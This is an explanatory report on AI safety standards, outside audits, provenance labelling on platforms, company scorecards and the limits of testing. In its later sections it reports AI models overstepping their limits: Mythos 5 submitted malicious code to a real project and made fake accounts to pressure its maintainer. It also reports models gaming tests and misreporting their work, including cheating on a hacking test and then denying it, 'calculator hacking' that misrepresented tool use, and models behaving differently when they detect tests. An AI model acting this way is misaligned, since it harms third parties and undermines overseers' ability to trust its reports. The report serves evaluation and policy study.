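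The exercises also showed that a shared method doesn't guarantee comparable scores. In the test of AI agents, the automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. A model that appeared safer in English than in Kiswahili might just have been graded more accurately in English. The Kenyan institute's staff were well placed to notice such errors in Kiswahili, but they didn't control the grading tools. Adan and colleagues can't tell from the documents whether Kenya chose this role or had no alternative.

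They found no joint test published after July 2025. Later that year, the network moved its focus from safety frameworks to measurement methods, with Britain as coordinator, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. Its members were still working out basic questions, such as how much evaluators should publish. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, summarises a Canadian proposal to publish as much as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withhold dangerous test data and jailbreak details.

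In the United States, the body now called CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary and don't give CAISI the power to stop a release. Its parent agency, NIST, also runs a wider consortium for outside organisations. NIST has dropped "safety" from the consortium's name and set up six task groups on measurement and evaluation.

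A British test in April 2026 showed how a voluntary arrangement can fall short. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that the UK institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak that would give users access to GPT-5.5's hacking abilities. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and confirmed the fix with its own tests, but the institute couldn't properly test the final safeguards. Its finding therefore applied to a version that customers would never use, and the public had only OpenAI's assurance that the problem was fixed in the released version.

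### Levels of assurance

Readers could interpret outside checks more easily if every report stated how much the assessors had been able to see. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose:

| Level | What it involves | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; mostly concerns particular systems and relies more on information from the company | Starting point for all frontier developers |
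| 2 | More confidential access, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider examination of systems, procedures and risks | Research and trials; not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Research and trials; not yet feasible |

Auditors would examine the whole company as well as its public models. A developer might test a chatbot carefully before release but let its own engineers use a more powerful model with few controls, and testing the chatbot wouldn't reveal this. Auditors would also state in each report the conditions under which its conclusions held, and the report would lapse when those conditions changed. A finding might become invalid within days if the developer added a new filter, but an assessment of how managers make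 decisions could stay valid for longer.

The main difficulty is that auditors often depend on the companies they audit. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing auditors' financial ties, limiting moves between auditing and industry jobs, and exploring ways to pay auditors without relying on the developer. They also want a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from its proposals. The levels are still useful, because they discourage an assessor from presenting a brief test as a full audit.

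### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, is a good example of what a well-informed outsider can establish. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend.

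METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk. But METR thought the risk was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. The reason matters because a more capable model would need a new assessment if the risk was low due to limited abilities, whereas the conclusion might still apply if good safeguards were keeping the risk low.

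METR had access to confidential material, including examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report. These examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR couldn't establish that the models were safe. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. More access might not solve this, because some models can detect tests and may behave differently during them. Without a reliable test, a reviewer who finds gaps in a company's argument can't fill them.

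METR also depends on developers' cooperation. It runs trial risk assessments with several of them, and they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Adan and colleagues cite research suggesting that such dependence can discourage evaluators from publishing findings that might lose them future access. METR's blunt criticism of Anthropic suggests that it wasn't deterred in this case, but a less established evaluator might find it harder to take the same risk.

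## Do companies and platforms follow the standards they back?

Companies only partly follow marking standards. Outsiders can test this directly by posting an AI-generated picture and seeing whether a label appears. When Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tried this in October 2025, five large platforms labelled about a third of the posts. Outsiders checking whether developers keep their promises about testing mostly have to grade what the developers publish, so they learn more about the developers' policies than about what they actually do.

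### How many image generators mark their pictures?

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, checked 50 widely used image generators before European law required any marking. The sample ranged from ChatGPT and Midjourney to small phone apps that use other companies' models. They asked each generator for at least two pictures, including a PhD student and an obvious deepfake, usually of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then searched the files for metadata, Content Credentials and any invisible watermark that public software could detect.

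Nineteen generators (38%) put a machine-readable mark in at least some of their pictures. Twelve used metadata, five of them in C2PA's format, and eight used an invisible watermark. Only Google's Gemini used both. Nine generators (18%) could put a visible label on the deepfake, but five of those let users avoid it, sometimes by paying for a subscription.

Companies that ran their own model on their own website were the most likely to mark their pictures. Eight of the ten did, compared with 11 of the other 40 generators. Marks were often missing when one company's model was built into another company's product. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs, for example, supply watermarking software with their open-weight models, but the researchers found no watermark in pictures from many of the apps that used those models. This result suggests that many app makers won't add a mark if they have to do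 it themselves, which may be why the EU's code of practice encourages model developers to build one in.

The true figure may be higher than 38%, because the researchers may have missed watermarks that companies kept secret. Some apps also had no download button, and saving a picture another way may have removed its metadata. The study counts a little-known app the same as ChatGPT, so it doesn't show what share of all AI pictures carried a mark. That share was probably higher than 38%, since the biggest companies were the most likely to mark their pictures.

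### What happens when someone posts a marked file

A mark on the original file helps viewers only if platforms keep it when the file is posted. In October 2025, Washington Post reporters made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that it carried Content Credentials naming OpenAI and stating that AI had made it. They then posted it to eight social platforms with the default settings. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) reports that all eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube showed a notice, which viewers had to click on the video's description to see. It read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI.

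One video isn't enough to tell how often a platform fails, and the companies had promised different things. TikTok and LinkedIn had said in 2024 that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video, so they broke a specific promise. Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images. Snapchat had no apparent connection with C2PA, and X had left the coalition after Elon Musk bought the company.

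Indicator's audits are better evidence because they used many more files. In the first audit, its staff published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube over three weeks. The platforms correctly labelled 169, or 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

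Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The results depended heavily on whose generator had made the file, according to an analysis by IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body:

| Platform | Share labelled, March 2026 | Which generators' content it recognised |
|---|---|---|
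| LinkedIn | 67% | All of OpenAI's and Google's, but not Meta's |
| Pinterest | 67% | OpenAI's and Meta's, but not Google's |
| YouTube | About 50% | All of OpenAI's, but not Meta's |
| TikTok | About a third | Not Meta's |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105 images) | Some of Meta's |

The platforms missed so much AI-generated content partly because Meta, OpenAI and Google stored the same information in different places. All three used an IPTC field for how a picture was made, but Meta put it in ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put it inside a C2PA manifest. LinkedIn apparently read only the manifest and Instagram only the ordinary metadata. Pinterest read both but couldn't interpret Google's manifest, because Google and OpenAI used different versions of the specification.

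All three companies sit on C2PA's steering committee, so they had already agreed on a format. They still ended up close to the bad outcome in the format game, where neither firm's software can read the other's marks. Agreeing on a specification evidently isn't enough if companies adopt different versions of it or a member keeps using something else.

IPTC recommends that generators write the field in both places, which would be a fairly easy fix. Its managing director, Brendan Quinn, told Indicator that platforms could implement C2PA tomorrow and "simply need the will to prioritize it." Google had told the Washington Post that adoption would take time. Both are partly right. Reading several versions of a changing specification takes some engineering, but that doesn't easily explain why Instagram failed to recognise most of the images, since its owner, Meta, made one of the three generators.

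The improvement between the audits is only a rough estimate, because neither used a random sample of what people post and the second used different files from the first. Indicator tested content from companies that say they mark it. Platforms would presumably label a smaller share of pictures from generators that add no mark.

### Where the mark gets lost

A file can lose its mark, or the mark can become useless, at four points on the way to a viewer:

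| Stage | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | The tool doesn't write a mark | In October 2025 the version of Sora for software developers added neither Content Credentials nor a visible watermark |
| Upload | The platform deletes the metadata, often to save space or protect privacy | All eight platforms in the Washington Post's test removed the credentials |
| Recompression | The platform makes a smaller copy, which no longer matches the hash in the credential | Any platform that compresses a picture without signing a new manifest |
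| Display | The platform reads the mark but shows no label, or puts it where few people look | YouTube's notice in the video description |

The Washington Post compared the file only before and after posting, so its test can't show whether a platform deleted the credentials at upload or lost them during recompression. This matters to engineers because a platform that stopped deleting credentials would still have to write new ones for its compressed copies.

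Platforms choose whether to show users the marks they detect. Andy Parsons of Adobe, one of the main people behind C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it internally without showing it to users. A platform may have good reasons for this, such as Meta's worry that labels will mean little once AI has touched most posts. But viewers then get no benefit from the mark, even if it survived every step before display.

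Small losses at each step add up. If 80% of generators marked their content, 80% of platforms kept the mark and 80% of those platforms showed a label, viewers would see a label on only about half of AI content (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51%).

Invisible watermarks would help with the middle two stages, but only if a platform can detect them. When the Washington Post ran its test, OpenAI did not share its detector for Sora's hidden marks, and Google had not released its SynthID detector to the public.

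### Have the 2026 laws changed anything?

California's law required large providers to offer a public detector from 2 August 2026. That month, Indicator and the human rights group WITNESS looked for detectors from 13 companies with enough monthly traffic to fall under the law. The companies included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Midjourney, Mistral, the voice company ElevenLabs and the music generator Suno.

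The investigators could find no dedicated public detector for seven of the 13 companies. Of the other six companies' detectors, only one recognised every image from its own company's generator. This is a poor result, since the task should be easy for a company that knows what mark to look for.

Some companies may have been slow to comply rather than unwilling. EBU Spotlight (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union, lists Meta and TikTok among the large companies that introduced detectors in the months around the deadline, and Google opened its detector globally in October. European law also gave existing systems until December to comply. The test examined detectors rather than labels on platforms, so the March figures are still the best guide to what users see. California's rules for platforms do not start until January 2027.

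David Evan Harris, who helped write the California law, said the March audit showed companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously." That overstates the results, because three platforms labelled everything from OpenAI and most platforms improved within five months. But the August test shows that a legal duty doesn't guarantee working detectors on the day it takes effect.

### Do labels change what viewers believe?

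The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara of Britain's Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, who found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake. This is a reason to show labels, but a viewer who knows that a video is fake may still be influenced by it. Someone who sees a labelled clip of a politician taking a bribe could accept that AI made it and still think worse of the politician.

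Patchy labelling could also mislead people about unlabelled content. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 pictures on a platform are AI-generated. If the platform labels 67 of them, as LinkedIn and Pinterest might, then 33 of the 933 unlabelled pictures are AI-generated, or 3.5%. If it labels 14, as Instagram might, the figure is 86 out of 986, or 8.7%. With no labels at all it would be 10%, so in the Instagram case a missing label is only weak evidence that a picture is real. Maurice Jakesch, who studies computational social science at Bauhaus University in Weimar, warned in Indicator's March report that incomplete labelling could have unexpected effects on trust online.

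### Scoring the White House commitments

Researchers can't check whether a company tests its models properly as directly as they can check a platform's labeling by posting a picture. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) therefore used companies' own publications to score the 15 that signed the White House pledge in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

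The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For example, a company got one point if it published evidence of red-teaming by its own staff and another if it had brought in outsiders. Two of them separately scored each company on each indicator, using evidence up to the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording in the pledge, such as "protect children", which did not specify what a company must do.

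The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for individual commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking and provenance | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

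Much of marking's large apparent lead over testing comes from the way companies were scored. The marking commitment covered only audio and visual content, and companies that made no such content automatically got a full score. The eight that did make it averaged 84%. The scores measured only whether a company had published evidence of a marking system. Meta got a full score, yet in March 2026 Indicator found that it apparently wasn't adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai service.

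Companies scored lowest on their commitment to protect model weights, the parameters that a thief could copy and run without the developer's filters. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The figures differ because Palantir is listed among the companies that scored zero but has full marks in the detailed table. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies published nothing that earned a point.

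The low red-teaming score is more worrying for the development of testing standards. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every type of risk named in the pledge. Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74% across all commitments, compared with 41% for the other companies. The Forum may have helped its members score higher, but they also have the most advanced models and the most staff to write about them.

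The scores can't show whether the pledge changed anyone's behaviour. A company that had tested its models for years would get the same point as one that started because of the White House pledge. Companies also got credit for positive steps even if their other actions undermined those steps. Meta, for example, earned the child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

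### Grading the safety frameworks

The White House pledge was vague, so a company could reasonably disagree about what it required. Each company writes its own frontier safety framework, and a precise one would let outsiders check the company's decisions against its promises. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined whether the 12 frameworks published after the Seoul summit were precise enough to allow that check.

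The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks, and how it makes decisions. The researchers scored each criterion from 0% to 100%, giving more credit for firm commitments. For example, a company that says it "will" pause development under certain conditions scores higher than one that says it "may consider" doing so.

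Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice that any company had already written down for each criterion.

The gaps were similar across the industry:

- Companies had almost no process for finding kinds of risk that weren't already on their lists.
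- No company scored 25% or more for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because words such as "severe" had no measurable meaning.
- Plans for preventing a loss of control over AI were mostly research directions.
- Seven of the 12 frameworks gave internal auditors no role, and most didn't name a senior executive responsible for risk.

A score doesn't prove that a company is careful or careless. The researchers chose a demanding benchmark, based on practices that aviation and nuclear power had decades to develop, so a careful company could still score low. A framework could also earn points for having a clear threshold even if the threshold was much too high to catch a dangerous model. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third, and the researchers disclose this connection.

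The study mainly covers what companies promise, but it includes some evidence about whether they keep those promises. Six companies that had promised a framework at Seoul, including Mistral and Zhipu, hadn't published one. xAI had committed to sharing its evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report them. An early draft of xAI's framework had set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the cyberattack thresholds when it came out in July 2025, and the final framework, published in August, no longer contained them.

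### The 2026 safety index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), the newest broad scorecard, gives similar results. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence from up to 3 June, including public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

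| | White House commitments (Wang and colleagues) | Frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | Safety Index (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence from** | To the end of 2024 | 2025 | To June 2026 |
| **Anthropic** | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| **OpenAI** | 83% | 33% | C |
| **Google or Google DeepMind** | 77% | 20% | C |
| **Meta** | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| **Microsoft** | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
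| **Amazon** | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| **xAI** | Didn't sign | 16% | F |

The three columns measure different things, so a fall from 80% to 34% doesn't mean Anthropic became less safe. Anthropic and OpenAI lead in all three, which is some reason to trust that part of the ranking. But the last two scorecards aren't independent, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence when it assessed frameworks.

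The index's reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. The testing game predicts this, since a firm that stops alone bears the whole burden. These revisions also make compliance hard to measure, because a company can avoid technically breaking a promise by rewriting it before it becomes inconvenient. Stelling and colleagues found earlier revisions of this kind and called for companies to publish a list of changes with reasons.

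The institute is an advocate as well as an assessor. It organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several of its reviewers have strong concerns about advanced AI. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company that never supported such a ban loses credit, although it hasn't broken any standard. The reviewers could also weight each indicator as they liked, so the letter grades are best read as informed opinion. The finding about weakened pledges is more reliable because anyone can compare the old and new documents.

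### What the companies reply

Companies have contested the scorecards more than the labelling audits. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok didn't dispute Indicator's October findings and said labelling would improve with time. Mistral told Axios that the safety index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can choose their own safety controls. It added that outside scrutiny of open models guards against a few companies deciding in private what is safe.

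Mistral has a point about some of the criteria. A developer can't monitor how people use a model that runs on their own computers, so it will do badly on any measure of monitoring. But a company that releases open weights can still publish a safety framework. Mistral promised one at Seoul and, according to the index, still had none two years later.

Some companies also claimed credit that the researchers didn't give them. Meta counted its public reports on its models as sharing information with other companies and governments, but Wang and colleagues gave points only for information that wasn't already public. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws, but hadn't stated that the programme covered its AI systems. Both disputes arose because the pledge could be read in more than one way.

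The most serious objection, which all three groups of researchers accept, is that public documents miss what companies do in private. Only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could keep the other seven and still score badly. Secrecy is especially reasonable about how companies protect model weights, because a detailed account would help a thief. However, at least one company had published something on each of the three security indicators, so the others could probably say more without much risk.

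Private evidence can also count against a company. After seeing confidential examples from Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared from the public evidence. The scorecards could therefore be too generous or too harsh, and only assessors with access to the companies can find out which.

### What happened with Responsible Care

In Responsible Care, an older industry programme, members reported on themselves and faced no penalties. The American chemical industry's trade association set it up in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s. Polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so even a careful company had reason to want its competitors to improve.

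Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which included more than 100 management practices, but members set their own targets. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without stating how much, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent in a report signed by the chief executive, which nobody outside the company had to check. When Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the programme in 2000, the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

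King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, explain how this could make matters worse. Without the programme, each company would respond to public pressure in its own way, and outsiders could learn something from the differences. A shared badge makes good and bad companies look alike, an effect they compare to a smoke screen. The worst polluters then have the most to gain from joining, and once in, they have little reason to spend money on improvement. The same could happen with AI if customers treated membership of C2PA or the Frontier Model Forum as proof of good practice.

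King and Lenox also considered why a programme without penalties might work. Members could embarrass a laggard at meetings, come to share higher standards, or learn cheaper ways to cut pollution. But they found little evidence that the programme worked. In one of their statistical models, members reduced pollution more slowly than non-members. In a second model, which relied on plants that had joined or left the programme, the effect was not statistically significant. Few plants had joined or left, so this second estimate was imprecise.

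Companies also choose whether to join, which makes it hard to compare members with non-members. Those with the most trouble cutting pollution might join to get help, which would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by using information about a company's other plants. In their example, local pressure to clean up a plant in New Jersey might persuade Dow Chemical to join Responsible Care, but wouldn't directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. If the programme worked, joining for this reason should still have made the Louisiana plant cleaner.

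The study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that members' plants didn't reduce their pollution, relative to their size, any more than comparable plants did. In several versions of the analysis, members' air pollution, weighted by toxicity, was 7–9% higher. The average plant was cutting this pollution by about 6% a year, so joining the programme would have cancelled roughly a year of progress. The estimates assume that a company doesn't apply what it learns at one plant to the others, and are less reliable if it does.

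The industry changed the programme in 2002. An industry representative told the Duke Chronicle (2002) that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme required third-party verification. The data in both studies end before certification began, so they can't show whether it helped. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger limit their conclusion to programmes with neither outside certification nor penalties. Because Responsible Care lacked both, their results also can't show which mattered more.

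### How close is the comparison with AI?

The early AI commitments resemble Responsible Care. Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and reports on its own progress, and the Frontier Model Forum can't punish a member that does little. King and Lenox point out that competition law restricted what the chemical association could do to its members. AI developers face the same problem. The motives look similar too. Nash found that trade associations' environmental codes appeared in industries that the public considered unsafe or untrustworthy.

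The two cases differ most in what outsiders can measure. American chemical plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so researchers could compare members with non-members. Nobody has a comparable figure for how much a developer has reduced the risk of a biological attack. Wang and colleagues' finding that Forum members score higher than other companies doesn't contradict the chemical studies, because it measures what companies had disclosed at one moment, whereas the chemical studies followed actual pollution over several years. Companies could also get high disclosure scores by publishing information to hide a lack of real safety improvements.

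Marking is closer to the chemical case in that Indicator can count labels much as researchers counted emissions. Its results have already shown which companies were falling behind, which makes it harder for a company to use C2PA membership to hide poor performance.

The Forum is also much smaller than the chemical association, with six members rather than about 180. Each company therefore gets a larger share of the benefit from a good collective reputation and can watch the others more easily. This makes cooperation without penalties more plausible than it was for chemical companies, though it doesn't help with developers outside the group.

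The biggest change since Seoul is that Europe and California can now fine companies, something Responsible Care's association never did. The American nuclear industry shows how an industry body and a regulator can work together. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspects members' plants, and by 2000 it had twice passed its findings to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one case. AI companies' planned standards authority could do something similar if its members let it report failed tests to a government agency with the power to act.

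## Does standardisation make AI systems more predictable?

Supporters of standards hope they will make AI more predictable. This could mean that models behave as expected, that developers do, that the law treats developers consistently, or that test results forecast what happens in use. The last would matter to a government agency notified of a failed test by a standards authority, because the agency would want to know what the failure meant for people using the model. Standards help most clearly with the consistency of the law and least clearly with models' behaviour.

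### Model behaviour

Standard sizes let people predict that a bolt will fit, and shared safety tests might make AI systems predictable in a similar way. If every developer tested for the same failures and kept training until its model passed, a hospital could replace one chatbot with another and expect both to refuse the same dangerous requests. Researchers could check this by measuring whether failures in real use become rarer or less varied after developers adopt a standard. They can't do that yet, because too few developers have to pass any common safety test.

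The comparison with bolts is also weak because a factory sets a bolt's size directly, while a developer can only train a model and see what it does. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, says developers "cannot yet guarantee" that AI agents will always behave as intended.

A product's behaviour also depends on its scaffold, the instructions and software around the model. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) describes a scaffold that raised one model's score on a measure to the maximum and left another model's unchanged. Products built on models with the same test result could therefore behave differently. The paper recommends that evaluators keep the scaffold fixed and report which one they used.

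Standards can make the marking of AI-generated content more predictable than a chatbot's behaviour. A digital signature either passes a check or fails it, but no safety test can establish as definitely how a chatbot will answer a distressed teenager.

### Developers' conduct

Customers, governments and rivals can use a published rule to predict what a company will do when its model fails a test. This is particularly useful to rivals because, in the repeated version of the testing game, each firm keeps testing only while it expects the other to do the same.

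The best evidence would be a company that kept the same promise through several releases, even when doing so delayed a valuable product. According to the scorecards, several leading developers had instead weakened their promises to pause.

Access for outside testers has been hard to predict too. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September 2026 that the British institute wouldn't get to test new models from either company. Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month. Yet the institute's December findings include a pre-release test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic was free to do either, because British testing is voluntary. A standard makes conduct more predictable if breaking it has consequences for the company, so laws that hold developers to their own frameworks probably help more than pledges.

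### Legal treatment

The strongest argument for standards is that they help companies predict how the authorities will apply the law. Companies that sign the EU's marking code already know what the authorities will check. Formal standards can offer more, because a company that meets a recognised standard can expect a presumption of conformity, meaning that the authorities will presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

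*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that the AI Act's presumption of conformity will apply to companies that follow standards CEN and CENELEC are still drafting. A company that already follows ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, will have done much of the necessary work but won't get the presumption.

Researchers could confirm the benefit by checking whether regulators in different countries reach the same decision about similar products, and whether companies that follow a standard face fewer unexpected penalties. The EU's enforcement powers are too new for a pattern to have emerged. Even if both proved true, this would show only that companies can predict what regulators will do, not how their models will behave.

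### Forecasting what happens in use

A test would be most useful if people could use its result to predict how often a model would fail after release. Developers can check such a prediction by publishing it before release and then counting the failures.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how OpenAI tries to predict a new model's behaviour. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's last answer, has the new model write a replacement and counts the bad answers. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI recorded forecasts for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about which tools the model had used. It also made forecasts for earlier models after they had been released.

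The median error across these forecasts was a factor of 1.5. If a model actually misbehaved 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast would have been 15 or about 7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. When a behaviour became much more or less common after a release, the method predicted the change far better than the difficult prompts OpenAI normally uses in launch decisions. That makes sense because difficult prompts are designed to provoke failures and are a poor guide to how often ordinary users will meet them.

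The method can't measure failures that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. If people sent a chatbot a billion messages a week, a failure at that rate would happen 5,000 times a week, so rarer failures could still affect many people. A chatbot would probably help with a biological weapon much less often than that, but a single case could be catastrophic. OpenAI accepts that simulation can't replace tests designed to provoke rare, severe failures.

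Companies usually can't share private conversations with outsiders, so OpenAI repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with recent private data to a factor of 2.44, but the results were still useful. An outside assessor could run the same conversations through every company's models, though nobody has yet shown how well that would work, since OpenAI tested only its own.

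### Certifying a process or a result

Process standards and performance standards offer different kinds of predictability. A process standard specifies how an organisation must work, and a performance standard specifies a result its product must achieve. For virology, a process standard might require a developer to choose a test, record the score and name the person who decides what to do about it. A performance standard would set the score above which a model would need extra safeguards.

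ISO/IEC 42001 is a process standard that requires an organisation to assign responsibility for AI, assess risks, act on them, check the results and improve. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) counts 38 controls in it, under nine objectives, and notes that companies must also assess the impact of systems that could seriously affect people. The standard doesn't define an unacceptable risk, which depends instead on the circumstances, a contract or the law.

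Accredited auditors can certify that a company meets the standard. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the certificate covers an audited process and doesn't certify that any particular system is safe, lawful or fair.

A company can pass an audit of its management system while its model behaves badly, as happened with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that its management system had received accredited certification. In July 2026, the UK's AISI gave the company's Mythos 5 model a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted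 malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

The attack caused no real-world harm. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic uses for its general-release models were off, so the test doesn't show how often customers would see such behaviour. It also doesn't show that the auditors made a mistake, because a company can have a sound procedure for finding and investigating bad behaviour and still train a model that behaves badly.

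A performance standard might have required the model to stay within the exercise in every run, and Mythos 5 would have failed. But a pass would have been weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that broke the rules in 7% of runs would still get through 43 runs without a failure about 4% of the time. Someone also has to decide what happens when a model fails. One benchmark developer whom Li and colleagues interviewed complained that a bad score had no clear consequences, while companies could use a good one to say "oh, my product is okay."

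The two kinds of standard can work together. *CEDAR-42001* (2026), which covers AI that controls physical machines, proposes adding a separate technical assessment of the system to the ISO audit without changing the audit's finding. A buyer could then see both whether a robotaxi company had good procedures and how well it had protected its cars' controls.

### When the test becomes a target

A shared test gives developers a score to aim for, and they may raise it without making the model safer. Economists call this Goodhart's law. Another developer interviewed by Li and colleagues said that anything becomes "a bad thing to measure after you've measured it enough times." Some interviewees also described saturation, when every model does so well that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

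MLCommons keeps half of AILuminate's prompts secret, which helps, but a model can also gain an advantage from knowing how the test is run. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites an experiment in which models trained on texts describing evaluation procedures refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks. A published standard also describes evaluation procedures, and it could end up in the training data of the models it is meant to test.

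Models can also act on their own to raise their scores. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reported that all five models in a British test of hacking skills cheated, and that most didn't admit it when asked. Their scores could therefore overstate their skill.

The usual solution is to replace tests before they stop being useful. Li and colleagues found no agreed rules for when to revise or retire a safety benchmark, and people continue to cite old ones long after conditions have changed. The researchers want industry and academics to write a shared standard for this. This would be a good use of a standard, because a developer that decided for itself when to retire a test could keep using an old one that its models pass easily.

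### One method, one blind spot

If every developer uses the same test, a failure that the test misses can reach every product. Suppose any one method has a 20% chance of missing a particular dangerous behaviour. If three evaluators use the same method on the same model, they will all get the same result, so the chance of missing the behaviour stays at 20%. If they use three independent methods, the chance that all three miss it is 0.8% (0.2³). Real methods are not fully independent, because evaluators read the same papers and copy each other's tests.

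OpenAI found a blind spot of this kind in GPT-5.1. The model sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking". It was the most common misaligned behaviour in the releases the company studied. When OpenAI later simulated the release with real conversations, an automated audit found the problem, so the company could have caught it before release. A standard that listed the failures to test for would probably have omitted this one, because nobody had thought of it.

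This is a good argument against a single compulsory test, but a weaker one against a compulsory minimum. Developers could all run one common test, so that buyers could compare their models, and then add their own methods. If someone finds a flaw in a shared method, one correction improves everyone's tests. The risk is that companies under pressure to release a product will do only the minimum.

### Are standards too early or too late?

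Standards can preserve practices that later turn out to be mistaken. The British institute normally gave models internet access during its hacking tests, but stopped after Mythos 5 targeted real people. If an international standard had required internet access to make the tests realistic, other evaluators might have had to keep taking the same risk until a committee changed the standard.

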